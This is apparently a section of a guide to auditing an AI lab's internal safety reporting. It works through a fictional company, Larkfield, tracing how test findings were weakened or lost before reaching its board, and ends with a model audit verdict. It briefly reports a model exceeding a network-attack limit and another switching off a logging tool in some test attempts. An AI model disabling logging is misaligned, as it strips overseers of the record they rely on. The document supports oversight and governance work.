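### Following the practice network result

The draw includes the tester's result. The checker follows it through each later version, taking the dates from the files' histories.

| Date | Record | What it says about the result |
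|---|---|---|
| March 9 | Test log | 6 successes in 40 attempts |
| March 10 | Tester's report | 6 in 40, limit 5, two successes doubtful |
| March 11 | Team lead's page | "Limited success on network attacks, retest under way" |
| March 13 | Launch checklist | "Mitigation in place" |
| March 16 | Appendix to the risk report | "Mitigation in place", with a green mark |
| March 16 | Committee minutes | Nothing |
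| March 23 | Retest log | 7 successes |

The count and the limit disappeared on March 11, and the retest disappeared two days later. The checker can't blame anyone for leaving the seven successes out of the March report, because the retest hadn't finished. She adds them to the list for the next report.

She then interviews eleven people separately, choosing them herself from the names in the files. The team lead says he left out the number because two of the successes were doubtful. His messages show no new evidence between March 10 and March 11, and he agrees that he could have written "four to six". The executive says the mitigation was an engineer's filter, and the engineer confirms that nobody had tested it.

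The interviews don't settle what the chief executive was told. The executive remembers telling him on March 14 that the filter was untested, but the chief executive remembers hearing only that the launch team had dealt with the problem. Neither made a note. The checker records both accounts and doesn't favor one because that witness is more likable.

Interviews can also reveal honest misunderstandings. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, its questions helped Anthropic notice that staff had miscommunicated about whether the company's training methods might make models' reasoning harder to monitor.

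### Comparing the findings with the board paper

The checker compares the last version of each finding with the appendix the directors received. One of the 31 findings never reached them. That answers the question she designed the sample for, but the committee now needs to know how many others are missing, so she traces the remaining nine findings.

| Result | Sample of 31 | Other nine | All 40 |
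|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived intact | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Arrived weakened | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Arrived too late | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Never arrived | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Can't be traced | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One of the two missing findings was the stopped run. The other came from a test in which the model switched off a logging tool in three of 50 attempts. A team lead had decided the test was faulty and left it out of his summary. He may have been right, but nobody checked the test.

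The untraceable finding is the one from the chat message, because Larkfield deletes chats after 30 days. PCAOB's standard suggests asking whether the auditor's conclusion would change if the missing item turned out to be bad. It wouldn't here, because the committee has a problem whether two findings were lost or three. She should also ask why the record is missing, since a routine deletion that applies to everyone is less suspicious than one somebody ordered in April.

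Before finishing the table, she showed her draft to the launch office, which disputed four of the results she had marked as weakened. For one, the office produced a repeat test that had finished before anyone changed the wording, and she moved that result to "arrived intact". For the other three it offered only arguments, so she kept them marked as weakened.

She opens the office's own list only after that. It has 35 findings and leaves out both of those that never arrived, the untraceable one, and two of the weakened ones. If she had worked from this list, she could have traced every item and reported that no finding had gone missing.

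### What another channel would add

A finding at Larkfield passes through four handoffs, from the tester to the team lead, the launch executive, the chief executive and the committee. If each handoff has a 0.9 probability of passing it on intact, the finding reaches the committee intact with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 66%. This is close to the checker's result of 26 out of 40, or 65%, so that result doesn't require anyone in the line to be especially careless.

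The committee is considering two more channels. An audit team that reads the logs might deliver half the findings, and an employee hotline might deliver 30%. A finding would then be lost only if all three channels missed it. The probability of a miss is 0.344 for the existing line, 0.5 for the auditors and 0.7 for the hotline. If the channels fail independently, we can multiply these to get a 0.12 probability that all three miss a finding, so the committee would receive about 88% of findings.

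This calculation does not account for an executive who wants to stop bad news. In the last three rows below, one executive blocks everything within her reach in a fifth of cases.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Delivered intact |
|---|---|---|
| Management line alone | 0.9⁴ | 66% |
| Line, auditors and hotline, with nobody blocking | 1 − (0.344 × 0.5 × 0.7) | 88% |
| Line alone, under the executive | 0.8 × 0.656 | 52% |
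| All three under the executive | 0.8 × 0.88 | 70% |
| Line under the executive, the other two outside her reach | (0.8 × 0.88) + (0.2 × 0.65) | 83% |

In the last row, the auditors and the hotline still work in the 20% of cases where she blocks the line. The probability that both miss a finding is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so they deliver 65% of the findings she tried to stop.

Larkfield could add more channels under the same executive, but they would never get through in more than 80% of cases, because she would still block all of them in one case out of five. Channels outside her control don't have this limit. The committee should therefore decide who controls the audit team and the hotline before it spends money on improving either.

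The gains would probably be smaller than the table shows, because the channels may not fail independently. A finding that is hard to explain may confuse the auditors as well as the managers. After a year, the committee can replace the guessed 0.5 and 0.3 with measured figures by checking what share of the findings in the logs each channel delivered.

### How much a clean result reassures

The checker has shown that Larkfield lost and weakened findings, but she has not shown that anyone did so deliberately to keep information from the committee. She found no instruction to remove a result, and no witness described one.

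How much her clean result should reassure her depends on how likely she thought suppression was beforehand and how good her check was. Suppose there is deliberate suppression at 20 of 100 companies like Larkfield, and her check catches it 60% of the time and never raises a false alarm. It would expose 12 of the 20 and miss eight. The 80 innocent companies would also get clean results, so eight of the 88 companies with clean results, or about 9%, would be hiding something. Her clean result therefore lowers the probability of suppression at Larkfield from 20% to about 9%.

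The right figure to use here is 60% rather than 95%, because 95% is only the chance that her sample included a dropped finding. She may trace such a finding without discovering why somebody dropped it, and people who suppress results on purpose tend to do it by telephone rather than in writing. The PCAOB's standard calls this kind of error nonsampling risk, and a bigger sample doesn't reduce it.

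The starting figure of 20% is a judgment, and the two missing findings might be a reason to raise it. If she starts at 40%, the same clean result lowers it to 21%. A second clean check of the same quality would lower the 9% to about 4%, but only if the second checker could find things that the first couldn't. If Larkfield withholds the same messages from both checkers, the second result lowers the figure much less.

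### The verdict

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. In a verdict on a reporting line, the checker also has to separate what she verified from what she took on trust and what the company refused to show her. Jurkovic and colleagues did part of this by stating the limits of their access at the top of their review of Anthropic.

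If the company's version is misleading, the reviewer should say in which direction. After comparing the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, METR wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Readers can't see the evidence, but they can infer from METR's statement that there was more acceleration than the public report suggests.

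Refusals are the hardest part to write. METR found that it couldn't always describe a redaction clearly without giving away the secret. The checker can still name the type of record, the reason the company gave, and the conclusion that suffers. Her verdict on Larkfield might read:

> Larkfield's risk report of March 16 did not give the board's safety committee a reliable account of the evidence against the launch. The checker identified 40 adverse findings from the period up to March 12. Of these, 26 reached the committee intact, nine arrived weakened, two arrived after it had approved the launch, two never arrived, and one could not be traced. The committee approved the launch without learning that the model had exceeded the company's limit for network attacks. This review corresponds to AAL-2. The checker built her own list of findings from test logs, computing bills and interviews with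 eleven people without their managers. She then read the surviving versions of each finding, dated them from system records, and compared them with the paper the directors received. She took on trust that Larkfield gave her complete logs, which she could check only against the number of runs on the bills. She did not repeat any tests, so she cannot confirm the scores. The launch executive and the chief executive disagree about what she told him on March 14, and no record shows who is correct. Larkfield refused to provide its lawyers' notes on the launch, which it considers privileged, and two executives' private messages, which it said concerned personnel matters. The checker found no evidence that anyone deliberately suppressed a finding, but because of these refusals she cannot rule it out. Before its next vote on a launch, the committee should receive every result that crossed a limit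 directly from the test logs, with the score and the limit. It should also ask for the two executives' messages itself. Larkfield removed nothing from this verdict. It disputed four results, and the checker changed one after seeing new evidence.
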